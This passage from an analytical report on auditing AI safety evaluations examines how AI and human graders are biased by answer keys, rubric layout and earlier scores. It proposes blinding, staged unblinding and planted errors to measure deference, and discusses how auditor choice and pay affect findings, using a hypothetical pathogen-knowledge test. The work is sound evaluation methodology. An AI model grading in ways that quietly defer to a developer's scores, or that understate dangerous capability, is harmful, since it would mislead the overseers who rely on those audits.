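Changing the instructions helped only a little. On SciQ, GPT-4o was 48.7 percentage points less accurate at applying absurd keys than correct ones. Telling it to judge solely by the reference reduced the gap to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step widened the gap to 66.2 points, but narrowed it from 22.0 points to 17.8 for plausible wrong keys. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, by Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, found that models told to grade persuasive writing on rhetoric alone still scored a bare assertion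 that agreed with their trained beliefs higher than a well-made argument against them.

### Rubrics and worked examples

A rubric's layout, as well as its content, can change the scores an AI grader gives. Li and colleagues listed the score descriptions from 5 down to 1 instead of from 1 up to 5 and changed nothing else of substance. On a set of 2,780 responses, this changed 24 per cent of GPT-4o's scores and 46 per cent of those from Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. The affected scores moved by a little over one point on average.

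GPT-4o's scores matched human scores slightly better in the reversed order, with a correlation of 0.58 instead of 0.57. Neither order is the right one, so an auditor that copies the developer's layout copies an arbitrary choice. The auditor can measure how much that choice matters by running the test both ways.

Li and colleagues also added a sample answer with a score attached. When the sample was worth between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models became more likely to give the same score to the response they were grading. A full-mark sample changed about 46 per cent of GPT-4o's scores, more than the reversed rubric did, but it produced the closest match with human scores. Li and colleagues therefore recommend giving graders only a full-mark answer. A developer's prompt may instead include worked examples of responses that deserve no credit, which is a problem for an auditor that inherits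 it.

AI graders can also be stricter than people. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), human raters who had the official answers marked 72 per cent of a model's legal answers correct, while an AI grader passed about 62 per cent. The two agreed on 88 per cent, and in nearly all the other cases the people accepted an answer that the AI grader rejected, for example because it was accurate but underspecified. On a test of dangerous knowledge, a similar gap would make a model score about ten points lower, and so look safer, than it would with human raters.

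Adding graders from other companies helps less than one would hope, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 92 mistakes that a specialised grading model made on HealthBench, a test of medical answers. Three general-purpose models repeated the same wrong verdict 55.8 per cent of the time. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 27.5 per cent. Combining the three models' verdicts did not beat the single most accurate grader on any of the tests, although the researchers picked that grader with hindsight.

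*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) comes closest to the subject matter of a safety audit. Its AI graders agreed fairly well on whether a model had refused a violent request, but much less on whether a response was safe. The paper also warns against relying on raw agreement when one label dominates. If two graders each label a random 95 per cent of responses "safe", they will agree about 90 per cent of the time.

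### An earlier score left in the prompt

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of how earlier scores affect AI graders. GPT-5.2 wrote 20 answers of decent quality, including summaries, code reviews and short creative pieces. Eight other models graded each answer from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one version of the prompt, the grader saw only the task, the answer and the rubric. In another, it also saw a statement that the answer was a revision, the attempt number, and a "prior score" that the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark.

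Of 192,000 attempted gradings, 185,271 produced usable scores. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when the prompt included the earlier score. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's average score fell by 0.41 points and its pass rate by 14 percentage points. Scores from two of the Llama models barely changed, and the effect was weak for code reviews. The gradings cover only 20 texts, so they measure the effect on those texts precisely, but it is uncertain how far the result extends to others.

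It is also unclear how much of the drop came from the earlier score itself, because the same lines told the grader that the text was a revision. When Kapetanovic and colleagues varied the earlier score for one creative piece, a 1.0 and a 3.9 had about the same effect on GPT-4.1's grade. On a different text, a lower earlier score reduced GPT-4.1's grade further. They tested no earlier scores above the pass mark, so they could not tell whether a high one raises grades. The downward effect is the relevant one for the pathogen audit, since "no credit" is a low grade.

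A second experiment more closely resembles an auditor checking a developer's work. A company had used an AI classifier to sort marketing messages into three categories, one of them for prohibited content. People supplied the correct labels for 441 of the messages, and the classifier had got 222 of those wrong. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6 per cent of these errors when it labelled the messages without seeing the classifier's label, and 11.3 per cent when the prompt included it.

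The researchers planted a wrong label in the prompt for each of the 219 messages that the classifier had got right. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these messages fell from 76.3 to 68.5 per cent. Of the 167 messages it had labelled correctly without a hint, it switched 17 to the planted label.

A warning to disregard the earlier judgement worked in one experiment and failed in the other. With the warning, GPT-4.1 labelled messages as accurately with a planted label in the prompt as without one. But when it scored a summary, the earlier score lowered the grade it gave by 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without. Step-by-step reasoning increased the drop to 0.63. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving out the earlier score wherever possible.

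Reading the grader's written reasons is unlikely to reveal the problem. In *The Silent Judge*, researchers labelled responses as the work of an expert, an ordinary person, an AI model or an unknown source. The labels shifted the verdicts of both graders tested, with "expert" favoured most. The graders' explanations almost never mentioned the labels and instead cited the quality of the content. An auditor therefore could not conclude that the developer's grade had no effect just because a grader's explanations didn't mention it.

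### The case for letting graders see the answer

*Graders Should Cheat* (Zhou, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) offers auditors a reason to show their AI graders more than the question and the response. It proposes giving the grader "privileged information", meaning a correct solution or guidelines for the particular problem, which the tested model never sees. Developers want to test their best models on problems at the limit of what any model can do. The grader is usually no better than the model under test, so it can't reliably tell a right solution from a wrong one. With privileged information, a weaker model can grade a stronger one.

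In *Graders Should Cheat*, AI graders given extra information came close to expert human graders on Olympiad-level mathematics. For Vibe-Eval, another of its tests, the paper compares each grader with the average vote of five people. Two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 tracked that average better than individual human graders did, and the larger version gained most from the extra information on the hardest questions. Individual people also improved with the extra information, but by less. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) had already found that models with a reference answer could accurately grade questions they had answered wrongly themselves.

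Withholding the reference answer also causes problems. Graders without one can be too generous (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026, *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*). *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 graders on 5,000 prompts without reference answers and found that their scores changed from run to run and bunched near the top of the scale.

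A grader without a reference answer can also be too harsh. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) used questions about statistics from a body of solar-cell research, with exact answers computed by a program. With the reference answer, Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with the computed verdict 99.4 per cent of the time. Without it, the model rejected 30.7 per cent of correct answers because it had no way to check the numbers. The two smaller models in the study still made many mistakes when given the reference answer. For example, Qwen3-8B accepted 17 per cent of wrong answers.

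*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) concludes that a reference answer helps a grader when it is the only acceptable answer and does harm when it is one of many. The evidence for the benefit is stronger. On 500 pairs, a reference raised a grader's balanced accuracy, which weights both kinds of error equally, from 0.645 to 0.919, though part of the gain came from correct answers repeating the reference. The harm appeared in summaries, where the grader flagged more correct sentences as errors, but the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods. It is still a reason for care when giving graders a reference for laboratory procedures, which often have several workable versions.

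### How good a key has to be

These findings conflict less than they first appear to. Zhou and colleagues assume that the privileged information is correct. Krumdick and colleagues show what happens when it isn't, and their figures allow a rough estimate of how good a key must be. Let *q* be the share of reference answers that are correct, and let *a* stand for the grader's agreement with experts when it has a right key, a wrong key or none. Showing the key improves the grades on average if

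*q* × *a*(right) + (1 − *q*) × *a*(wrong) > *a*(none)

With Krumdick and colleagues' kappas of 0.69, 0.21 and 0.46, this gives *q* > 0.52. Kappas don't combine exactly like this, and the threshold would differ for other graders and questions. But a key that is right only 60 or 70 per cent of the time might still be better than no key, and even the published test with the highest known error rate might meet the threshold.

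However, an auditor needs more than grades that are accurate on average. Mistakes in an answer key mostly lower a model's score, which makes the model look safer on a test of dangerous knowledge. In the pathogen example, the key was right for 95 per cent of the questions and the audit still reached the wrong conclusion. The auditor should keep the key but have its own experts check it before grading starts, particularly where the tested model and the key disagree. Krumdick and colleagues also treat verified reference answers as the minimum.

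The argument for giving an AI grader privileged information does not extend to the developer's grades. An expert can check a reference answer once, without looking at any response, but a grade is the developer's verdict on the same response that the auditor has to judge. An auditor whose AI grader saw the developer's grades would no longer have a second opinion to compare with them. The grader might still become more accurate, as some exam markers did when they saw first marks, because a developer's real grades would usually be partly right, unlike the random earlier scores that Kapetanovic and colleagues used, which could only mislead.

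Most of these experiments used graders that are no longer current. GPT-4o was the strongest grader in both Li and colleagues' study and Krumdick and colleagues' study. The newest in Lee and colleagues' study was GPT-5, from August 2025, and Kapetanovic and colleagues' commercial models were GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. Claude Opus 5.5 is much more recent, but the solar-cell study reports its grades only with a correct key or with none. No published study appears to have planted wrong references or earlier scores in prompts for the newest models. Guessing the results from older models would be risky, because GPT-4o and GPT-5, both from the same company, treated an absurd key in nearly opposite ways. An auditor would have to test its own grader by planting some wrong answers in the key.

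## How blinding works and how to measure what it changes

An auditor can blind its graders without any special technology. Someone decides which facts could bias a grader, withholds them until she has recorded a judgement, and then gives them to her. Choosing what to hide is the hard part, because most facts that could bias a grader could also help her. The methods come from forensic science and academic research on AI models. Nobody appears to have published a commissioned AI audit that uses all of them.

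### What an auditor can withhold

| Withheld from the grader | The risk it reduces | What the audit loses |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's grades | Repeating a grade, or looking for reasons to support it | An earlier reader who may have noticed something the grader missed |
| The reference answer | Marking down correct responses because the key is wrong | Accuracy on questions the grader can't answer herself |
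| The developer's rubric | Adopting a standard that is too strict or too lenient | A shared standard, so graders disagree more |
| The model's name | Favouring or distrusting a particular company | Staff time spent removing names and telltale formatting |
| The test condition, such as whether safeguards were on | Finding the difference that the grader expects | Context that might explain an odd response |
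| The result the client hopes for | Leaning towards a finding that pleases the client | Extra care with the responses that could decide the result |

The developer's grades are the easiest information to withhold from graders, who don't need them to judge a response. But withholding them removes a second opinion, which may be why Ofqual's lone blind markers did worse than examiners who could see the original marks. An auditor can recover some of the benefit of that second opinion by showing graders the developer's grades after they have done their own grading.

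Reference answers are harder to hide from graders. Some questions on a test of dangerous knowledge will be beyond any grader the auditor can hire, and a grader who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one adds only noise. For those questions, the auditor can have separate experts check the reference answer, then show it to the graders while still hiding the developer's grades. If a grader has a reasonable chance of answering a question, she can write down her own answer before seeing the reference, as the experts who checked GPQA did.

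A shared rubric makes graders more consistent. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of whether AI responses break certain design requirements, pairs of human annotators using the same rubric text as the AI grader agreed on 86.7 per cent of 180 yes-or-no judgements. AI graders also benefit from a rubric. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Morjaria and colleagues in which ChatGPT-4 scored medical students' short answers roughly 0.4 points higher than human graders did, on a five-point scale, when it had no rubric for the question. The difference disappeared when it had one. An auditor that removes the developer's rubric therefore has to replace it with another.

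Removing a model's name may not conceal its identity, because models have recognisable habits of phrasing and layout. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that AI graders recognise models from their own family and give them higher scores. Standardising headings and lists helps, but rewriting the sentences could change what a response says. The auditor can at least measure how often graders identify the model by asking them, after they finish grading, to guess which model wrote each response. If two models wrote equal numbers of responses and a grader guesses right 80 per cent of the time, the blinding has largely failed. Responses can also reveal the test conditions, since a batch full of refusals almost certainly came from a model with its safeguards on.

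An auditor can't entirely hide which result the client wants, since any virologist can guess that a developer would like a low score on a test about pathogens. But she doesn't need to know that the threshold is half of the questions answered correctly, or that the developer put its own model's score at 46 per cent.

### Why the order of disclosure matters

Outside evaluators have long asked developers for more access, and a rule that graders should see less seems to conflict with that request. A developer could even use the rule as a respectable excuse for withholding documents.

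In 2015 Dror and colleagues proposed a procedure for forensic examiners called linear sequential unmasking. A fingerprint examiner first analyses the mark from the crime scene and records what she sees, and only then looks at the suspect's print. She may revise her analysis afterwards, but she has to document the change. If she saw the suspect's print first, she might read its features into a smudged mark. In 2021 Dror and Jeff Kukucka extended the approach to expert decisions that don't involve comparing two samples. They advised examiners to order information by how strongly it could bias them, how objective it is, and how relevant it is to the task.

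These criteria also apply to the pathogen audit. If the software cut off a response at a length limit, the grader should know from the start, because that fact is relevant, objective and unlikely to bias anyone. The developer's "no credit" is relevant but could easily bias her, so she should see it last. The developer's launch date has no bearing on any grade, so the graders never need it.

The auditor can therefore hold every document from the first day, as long as the graders don't see any that would unblind them. The contract should require the developer to hand everything over and leave the withholding to the auditor's staff, so that the developer can't use blinding as an excuse to keep documents back.

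### A staged audit of the pathogen test

An auditor re-grading the 400 pathogen responses could first agree with the developer to check the claim that the model earns credit on fewer than half of the questions. They would also agree on how many people grade each response, how to resolve disputes and which figures to publish. According to UK AISI (the AI Security Institute), members of an international network of AI institutes agree that evaluators need to specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run a test. The developer would then deposit its grades and rubric with a custodian, a member of the auditor's staff who does no grading. The deposit prevents the developer from quietly changing its grades later.

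Next, the graders write their own rubric from the questions and the verified reference answers. This step would expose the developer's insistence on every temperature and concentration, because a grader who asks what a competent reader needs to finish the procedure may decide that one missing temperature doesn't matter. Many auditors will skip this step. Guidance for third-party evaluators from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, covers existing automated tests, and an evaluator who runs one inherits its criteria.

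Each grader applies the new rubric, records how confident she is, and submits her grades to the custodian, who locks them. The custodian then releases the developer's rubric but not its grades. The graders score the responses again under that rubric, and the custodian locks those grades too. Grading twice helps show whether a disagreement comes from the rubric itself or from how the developer applied it. If the model scores 52 per cent under the auditor's rubric and 46 per cent under the developer's, the developer probably applied its rubric correctly, and the disagreement is about whether the rubric is too strict. If the model scores 52 per cent under both, the developer's graders probably misapplied their own rubric.

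The custodian reveals the developer's grades and the reasons for them only after each grader has locked her own. A grader may then change her mind, but the software keeps her locked grade and records the new one beside it, with her reason. Another expert can check a reason like "Step five would ruin the sample," but not one like "On reflection, I agree with the developer." Many entries like the second suggest that graders are deferring to the developer.

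An adjudicator settles the remaining disputes. She sees each response with both grades and the reasons for them, in random order and without names, so she doesn't know which grade is the developer's. She should also check a random sample of responses on which the two sides agree, because both can be wrong.

Some disputes have no right answer. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a design in which evaluators first record their labels without having to reach a consensus. If two criteria still conflict after discussion, the published item keeps the adjudicator's note about the conflict. In the pathogen audit, the auditor could count twelve unresolved responses both ways and report a range of 195 to 207 credited responses. Because that range includes the threshold of 200, the audit couldn't confirm the developer's claim.

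Finally, the auditor publishes the developer's original score, its own locked scores, the adjudicated score, and the number of grades that changed at each stage. Item numbers and grades reveal little about pathogens, so most of this can be public. When details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers share them with an independent third party, which then contributes a statement to the developer's report.

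The main obstacle is likely to be a shortage of qualified people. Few experts know enough about dangerous pathogens, and fewer still have permission to read the responses. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, three people grade each response, each spending an average of eight minutes on it. Grading 400 responses once would therefore take 160 hours. Grading a random sample of 120 would take 48 hours, but the score would have a margin of error of seven or eight percentage points, which is too wide to tell 46 per cent from 50. The custodian, at least, doesn't need to be a biologist, but can't also adjudicate because they know who gave each grade.

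### Staged unblinding in a business-school test

Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, used a similar procedure to check an AI grader. Their test has 615 questions from 238 business-school cases. For each question, an automated process turned the instructor's solution into a checklist, and an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked each item on the checklist as met or not met. Three annotators with experience of grading business-school work then reviewed a sample. They could read the case and the instructor's solution throughout, but the software revealed everything else in stages:

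1. The annotator judged whether the question and the instructor's solution were usable.
2. She wrote her own checklist.
3. She saw the tested model's response for the first time and graded it against her checklist.
4. She saw the automated checklist and rated it.
5. She saw the AI grader's score and reasoning and rated them.
6. She compared the two checklists.
7. She compared the two scores and said whether she preferred one.

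The results cover ten assignments that all three annotators completed. Before seeing the AI grader's work, the annotators gave scores within ten percentage points of its score 40 per cent of the time. Two annotators came that close to each other 46.7 per cent of the time, so the AI grader disagreed with the annotators about as often as they disagreed with each other. It was also more lenient, by 6.4 points on average. After seeing its work, the annotators rated its scoring acceptable or mainly acceptable 96 per cent of the time.

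If Patel and colleagues had only asked people to review the AI grader's scores, readers would have seen the 96 per cent but couldn't have known that people working alone often reached quite different scores. The gap between 40 and 96 per cent doesn't measure deference, though, because "acceptable" is an easier standard to meet than "within ten points", and two people can value a business plan differently without either being wrong. On the one assignment where an annotator rejected the AI grader's score, the human scores ranged from 0 to 100 per cent.

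The sample was only ten assignments, and an auditor would need to fill two gaps in the procedure. The annotators saw the instructor's solution from the start, and the automated checklist was based on it, so an error in the solution could have affected both the grades and the checklist. In the last stage, the annotators stated preferences instead of revising their grades, so there is no log of changes. Patel and colleagues cite no forensic research and may have arrived at the method independently.

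Other AI researchers use simpler forms of blinding. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) had three AI graders score 918 responses from models whose internal activity had been changed to alter their behaviour. Two blinded annotators and an adjudicator then checked 180 of the responses. The researchers had specified this subset in advance, so they couldn't pick the responses that made the AI graders look best.

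### How deference raises agreement and hides errors

A simple model of pass-or-fail grading shows what an auditor gains by hiding the developer's grades. Let *e* be the share of the developer's grades that are wrong and *q* the share of responses that the auditor's grader gets right without help. Let *d* be the share on which she defers if she can see the developer's grade. Assume that her mistakes are unrelated to the developer's. A blind grader agrees with the developer when both are right or both are wrong:

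*B* = *q*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *q*)*e*

A grader who can see the developer's grades agrees every time she defers, and agrees at the blind rate on the other responses:

*U* = *d* + (1 − *d*)*B*

The blind grader catches a share *q* of the developer's errors. The sighted grader catches (1 − *d*)*q*.

The table applies this to the earlier example in which 40 of the developer's 400 grades were wrong and the true score was 204, or 51 per cent. It sets *e* at 0.10, *q* at 0.85 and *d* at 0.6. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from a real audit.

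| | Grader can't see the developer's grades | Grader sees them and defers on 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the developer | 312 of 400 (78%) | 365 of 400 (91%) |
| Developer's errors caught | 34 of 40 (85%) | 14 of 40 (34%) |
| Wrong grades in total | 60 | 48 |
| Score from the grader | 203 (50.7%) | 192 (47.9%) |
| Score if an adjudicator settles every disagreement correctly | 201 (50.3%) | 191 (47.7%) |

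The grader who defers to the developer makes fewer mistakes than the blind grader, because the developer is right more often than either grader. But most of her mistakes come from the developer, and three-quarters of the developer's errors lowered the model's score. Her result therefore falls below the threshold, while the blind grader's falls above it.

Even a perfect adjudicator can't fix this, because she sees only disagreements, and a grader who defers to a wrong grade doesn't produce one.

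Blind grading also creates many false alarms. The blind grader disagrees with the developer on 88 responses and is wrong on 54 of them, so treating every disagreement as the developer's mistake would be unfair. A single blind grader is also unreliable when the decision is close. In this example, her random mistakes would put the score below the threshold about a third of the time. Using the majority grade from three such graders would reduce that to about a fifth, if their mistakes were independent.

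An auditor can estimate *d* in a real audit without knowing any of the right answers. It divides the responses at random into two groups, hides the developer's grades in one group and shows them in the other, and compares the rates of agreement:

*d* = (*U* − *B*) ÷ (1 − *B*) = (0.912 − 0.78) ÷ (1 − 0.78) = 0.6

To detect a gap as large as the one between 78 and 91 per cent, the auditor would need about 114 independent responses in each group, at the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power (the chance of detecting a gap that exists). Responses to related questions provide less information than independent ones. Patel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.22 between scores on questions from the same case, with an average of 2.6 questions per case. If agreement in the pathogen audit clustered to the same degree, each group would need about 154 responses. Each group would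 also need several graders, since one unusually deferential grader could account for the whole difference.

The same formula gives a rough check on whether 0.6 is realistic. Applied to the exact agreement rates in Vidal Rodeiro's exam study, it gives a *d* of at most 0.40 for Greek and 0.34 for English. For the online workers who saw GPT-4's labels in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, the upper limit is 0.68 to 0.78, depending on the screen display. These are upper limits because the formula counts the entire rise in agreement as deference, including any part that came from people correcting their own mistakes.

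An auditor with only one group of graders can compare each grader's grades before and after the custodian reveals the developer's, but this would probably understate deference. A grader who has already chosen a grade may defend it, even though she would have accepted the developer's grade if she had seen it first.

Blind agreement can also reveal the developer's error rate if the auditor knows *q*, which it can estimate by mixing in responses whose correct grades are already certain. Rearranging the first equation gives

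*e* = (*q* − *B*) ÷ (2*q* − 1) = (0.85 − 0.78) ÷ 0.7 = 0.10

This estimate is unreliable when questions are too hard for the graders. If they do no better than a coin toss, *q* is 0.5 and blind agreement is 50 per cent however many errors the developer has made. The estimate is also too low if the auditor's graders and the developer's share the same misconceptions.

### Why Cohen's kappa does not remove deference

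Evaluators often report Cohen's kappa alongside raw agreement, but kappa corrects only for chance agreement, not for deference. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026), two blind annotators judged whether an intervention inside a small language model had restored its correct answers. They agreed 84 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.68, which implies that chance would have produced agreement of about 50 per cent.

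Kappa corrects only for agreement expected by chance, so copying the developer's grades raises it just as independent agreement would. In the pathogen illustration, kappa is 0.56 for the blind grader and 0.82 for the one who defers. On a widely used scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, the first is "moderate" agreement and the second is "almost perfect". A grader who copied all of the developer's grades would have a kappa of 1.

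### How planted errors reveal deference

A high rate of agreement can also come from a grader who makes good use of the developer's grades. Suppose she rereads a response whenever her grade differs from the developer's. She corrects 53 of the 54 mistakes she would otherwise have made where the developer was right, and she keeps her grade wherever she was right and the developer was wrong. She would agree with the developer on 365 of the 400 responses, the same number as the grader who defers, but she would still catch 34 of the developer's 40 errors.

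Planting some wrong grades, or seeded errors, separates these two graders. The custodian chooses 20 responses whose correct grade several experts have agreed on, and shows the wrong grade beside each one. The deferring grader would accept about 13 of them. The rereading grader would accept about 3, the same number that a blind grader would get wrong anyway. The formula for *d* works here too, using only the planted grades. For the deferring grader it gives

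(0.66 − 0.15) ÷ (1 − 0.15) = 0.6

For the rereading grader it gives zero.

The method resembles the blind proficiency tests that some laboratories give their staff. It may underestimate how much graders defer on borderline responses, because experts agree most readily on clear-cut ones, where a planted error is easy to notice. Graders who know the exact number of planted errors may look for that many and then relax. The auditor should plant wrong grades in both directions, since people might accept an undeserved "no credit" more readily than an undeserved "credit". Graders should agree in advance that they may be tested, as the fingerprint examiners in Dror's experiment did. The custodian must restore the real grades before anyone calculates a score.

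AI graders are easier to test this way because an auditor can plant hundreds of errors and run the same grader with and without them. Kapetanovic and colleagues ran a similar test by planting wrong labels in GPT-4.1's prompt.

### What evaluators should disclose about their graders

A reader can interpret an agreement figure only if the report explains what the graders had seen. McCaslin and colleagues wrote the most detailed proposal for such reports, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Their proposal has 28 criteria for reporting the results of chemical and biological tests, and a report can receive full, half or no credit on each.

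| What the report should cover | Needed for half credit | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Human graders | Their qualifications and affiliations | How many there were and how the evaluators recruited them |
| Grading process | What the instructions and rubric contain, and whether grading was blinded | How many people graded each response and how they settled disagreements |
| Agreement between graders | Whether it was high | A suitable statistic, such as Cohen's kappa |
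| AI grader | Which model it was | Any modifications to it |
| AI grading process | The rubric and instructions, and how the grader judged responses | A sample prompt, and whether the score combines several runs |
| Check on the AI grader | Whether the evaluators compared it with people or with another AI grader | How closely they agreed |

The criteria also cover whether the developer set its score thresholds before or after running the test. They measure only the quality of the report, so a badly designed test can earn full marks if the developer describes it honestly.

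A report that describes grading as "blinded" would be more useful if it also stated what the graders couldn't see and when they were allowed to see it, because the word can describe different arrangements. In the model answer that McCaslin and colleagues provide, the graders don't know whether a person or an AI model wrote each response. A developer could truthfully use the same word even if its graders had read an earlier set of grades.

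The same model answer shows why the rule for settling disagreements matters. Its invented graders discuss each dispute for 15 minutes and drop the response if they can't agree, which removes 7 per cent of the responses. That would be 28 of the 400 responses in the pathogen audit. If the blind grader's score was 203 out of 400 and 20 of the dropped responses had earned credit, the score would fall from 50.7 to 49.2 per cent, below the threshold.

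*Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a more demanding question, on what safeguards for blinding and independence evaluators used and how they assessed the quality of the blinding. One way to assess it would be to ask graders to guess the model. The paper also covers training for graders, consistency checks, and holdouts, which are questions that evaluators keep in reserve so that nobody can tune a model to them.

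The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes an initiative called Evals-consensus, which is using the Delphi method to look for agreement on evaluation practices among people from policy, academia, industry and evaluation. The method is a kind of staged unblinding, in which panel members answer questions separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and can then revise their own. The interests of these groups could easily diverge on holdouts, because keeping questions from the developer protects the test but also prevents the developer from checking them for errors.

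## How choosing and paying the auditor affects the findings

An auditor always knows who chose it and who pays it, even if a custodian hides the developer's grades from the graders. Brundage and colleagues report that most organisations assessing AI are funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from AI companies. Nobody appears to have measured how much this arrangement changes an AI audit's findings. Researchers have measured similar effects in pollution control, forensic psychology, accounting and credit rating, and some were large.

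### Why a flat fee leaves the incentive in place

If the developer in the pathogen audit pays a flat fee in advance, the auditor earns the same whether it reports 46 or 51 per cent. But the auditor may still suspect that it would lose the next contract if its report were harsh, even without any threat from the company.

An auditor that cared only about money would gain by being lenient if

(*r*(lenient) − *r*(harsh)) × *V* > *c* × *L*

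Here *r* is the chance that the developer rehires the auditor after each kind of report, *V* is the value of the future work, *c* is the chance that someone exposes a lenient report as wrong, and *L* is what the auditor would then lose. As an invented example, if a harsh report cuts the chance of rehire from 90 to 60 per cent and the future work is worth $2 million, a harsh report costs the auditor $600,000 on average. If a lenient report has a 5 per cent chance of being exposed and exposure would cost $5 million, a lenient report costs only $250,000 on average. The fee for the current audit isn't part of either calculation, so making it flat doesn't change the comparison.

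*V* includes access as well as money, because a non-profit that takes no fee still can't test unreleased models unless the developer supplies them. Brundage and colleagues also point out that public reports of safety problems can bring hostile press coverage, which gives developers a reason to hide problems and auditors a reason to soften their conclusions.

### Dishonest auditors, biased auditors and well-chosen auditors

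An auditor that makes this calculation and slants its report is being dishonest, but a client can also get a favourable report from honest people. *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, distinguishes the "hired gun" from the expert who leans towards the client without noticing, and from the outlier whose sincere but unusual views happen to suit the client.

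Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals often don't realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them, which they call "moral seduction". An auditor who wants to keep a client may repeatedly interpret ambiguous model responses in the client's favour and believe each time that she has been fair.

A developer can get an unusually low score by choosing among auditors, even if none of them is biased. Suppose three honest auditors would re-grade the pathogen test under slightly different standards, so that their scores vary around the true 51 per cent with a standard deviation of three points. If the developer could tell from their earlier reports which of them would give the lowest score, and hired that one, the result would average about 48.5 per cent, which is below the threshold.

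Penalties may deter an auditor who knowingly slants findings to please the developer. They do much less to correct an auditor who is biased but believes she is being fair. They also can't stop a developer from picking an auditor whose honest judgments are unusually favorable, because that auditor has done nothing wrong. Preventing this requires taking the choice of auditor away from the developer.

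### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that these incentives matter, and that changing them helps, is a field experiment in Gujarat, a state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the experiment with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had been hiring private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year.

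The system's formal rules were strict. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one would cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Some auditors evidently skipped readings. According to EPIC India, plants were unlikely to hire auditors who reported the truth.

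The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers picked about half of them at random and changed four things there:

- they assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and leave a small profit;
- engineers from technical colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks (the researchers call these visits backchecks);
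- in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at plants still under the old system, without the auditors expecting it. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 93 per cent of these plants as within the legal limit, but 59 per cent of the engineers' readings exceeded it. The auditors had reported 73 per cent of plants as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, but the engineers found 19 per cent in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as compliant.

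Under the new system, false reports of compliance were about 80 per cent less common. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants that hadn't chosen them, so the reform probably didn't just attract better auditors. The plants also responded by polluting less, and J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28 per cent.

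Duflo and colleagues can't tell which of the four changes made the audits more accurate, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. The bonuses for accuracy may have helped, since reported pollution jumped when they began, but the researchers hadn't randomised the timing. Checking auditors' work may also have helped. At plants under the old system, auditors were more accurate if an engineer had recently checked their work elsewhere, perhaps because they feared a check there too.

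The researchers also argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. If a plant can still choose its auditor, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even when some readings are checked. If a central fund pays too little to cover the measurements, a randomly assigned auditor will be independent but won't take them. Extra pay without checks leaves room for bribes. In terms of the sum above, random assignment makes *r* the same after either kind of report, while the checks raise *c*. Reports were still inaccurate under the reform. Auditors placed 39 per cent of particle readings in the band just below the limit, where the engineers found 14 per cent.

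A commissioned AI audit has the same basic structure as the Gujarat audits, in that the company picks the auditor, pays it and wants a number below a threshold. The pathogen developer's 46 per cent is the sort of result that filled the Gujarat reports. But the Gujarat auditors appear to have made up readings, which nobody has shown an AI auditor to have done, and their field was so corrupt that almost any reform might have improved it. Pollution readings were also easy to check. An engineer could take a standard instrument to the same chimney ten days later, whereas checking an AI audit properly requires the same version of the model and a second team of scarce specialists. The Gujarat regulator could also cut off a plant's electricity and water for refusing an audit, but AI developers mostly take part voluntarily and could withdraw if they disliked their assigned auditor.

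Certification and limits on repeat work are among the first reforms people suggest for AI auditing, but they may not be enough. Gujarat had both when nearly a third of readings were false.

### Experts who scored the same files for different sides

The Gujarat study shows that auditors' reports changed with their incentives, but it gives little evidence of what the auditors believed. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) tested whether working for one side changes an expert's judgement by itself.

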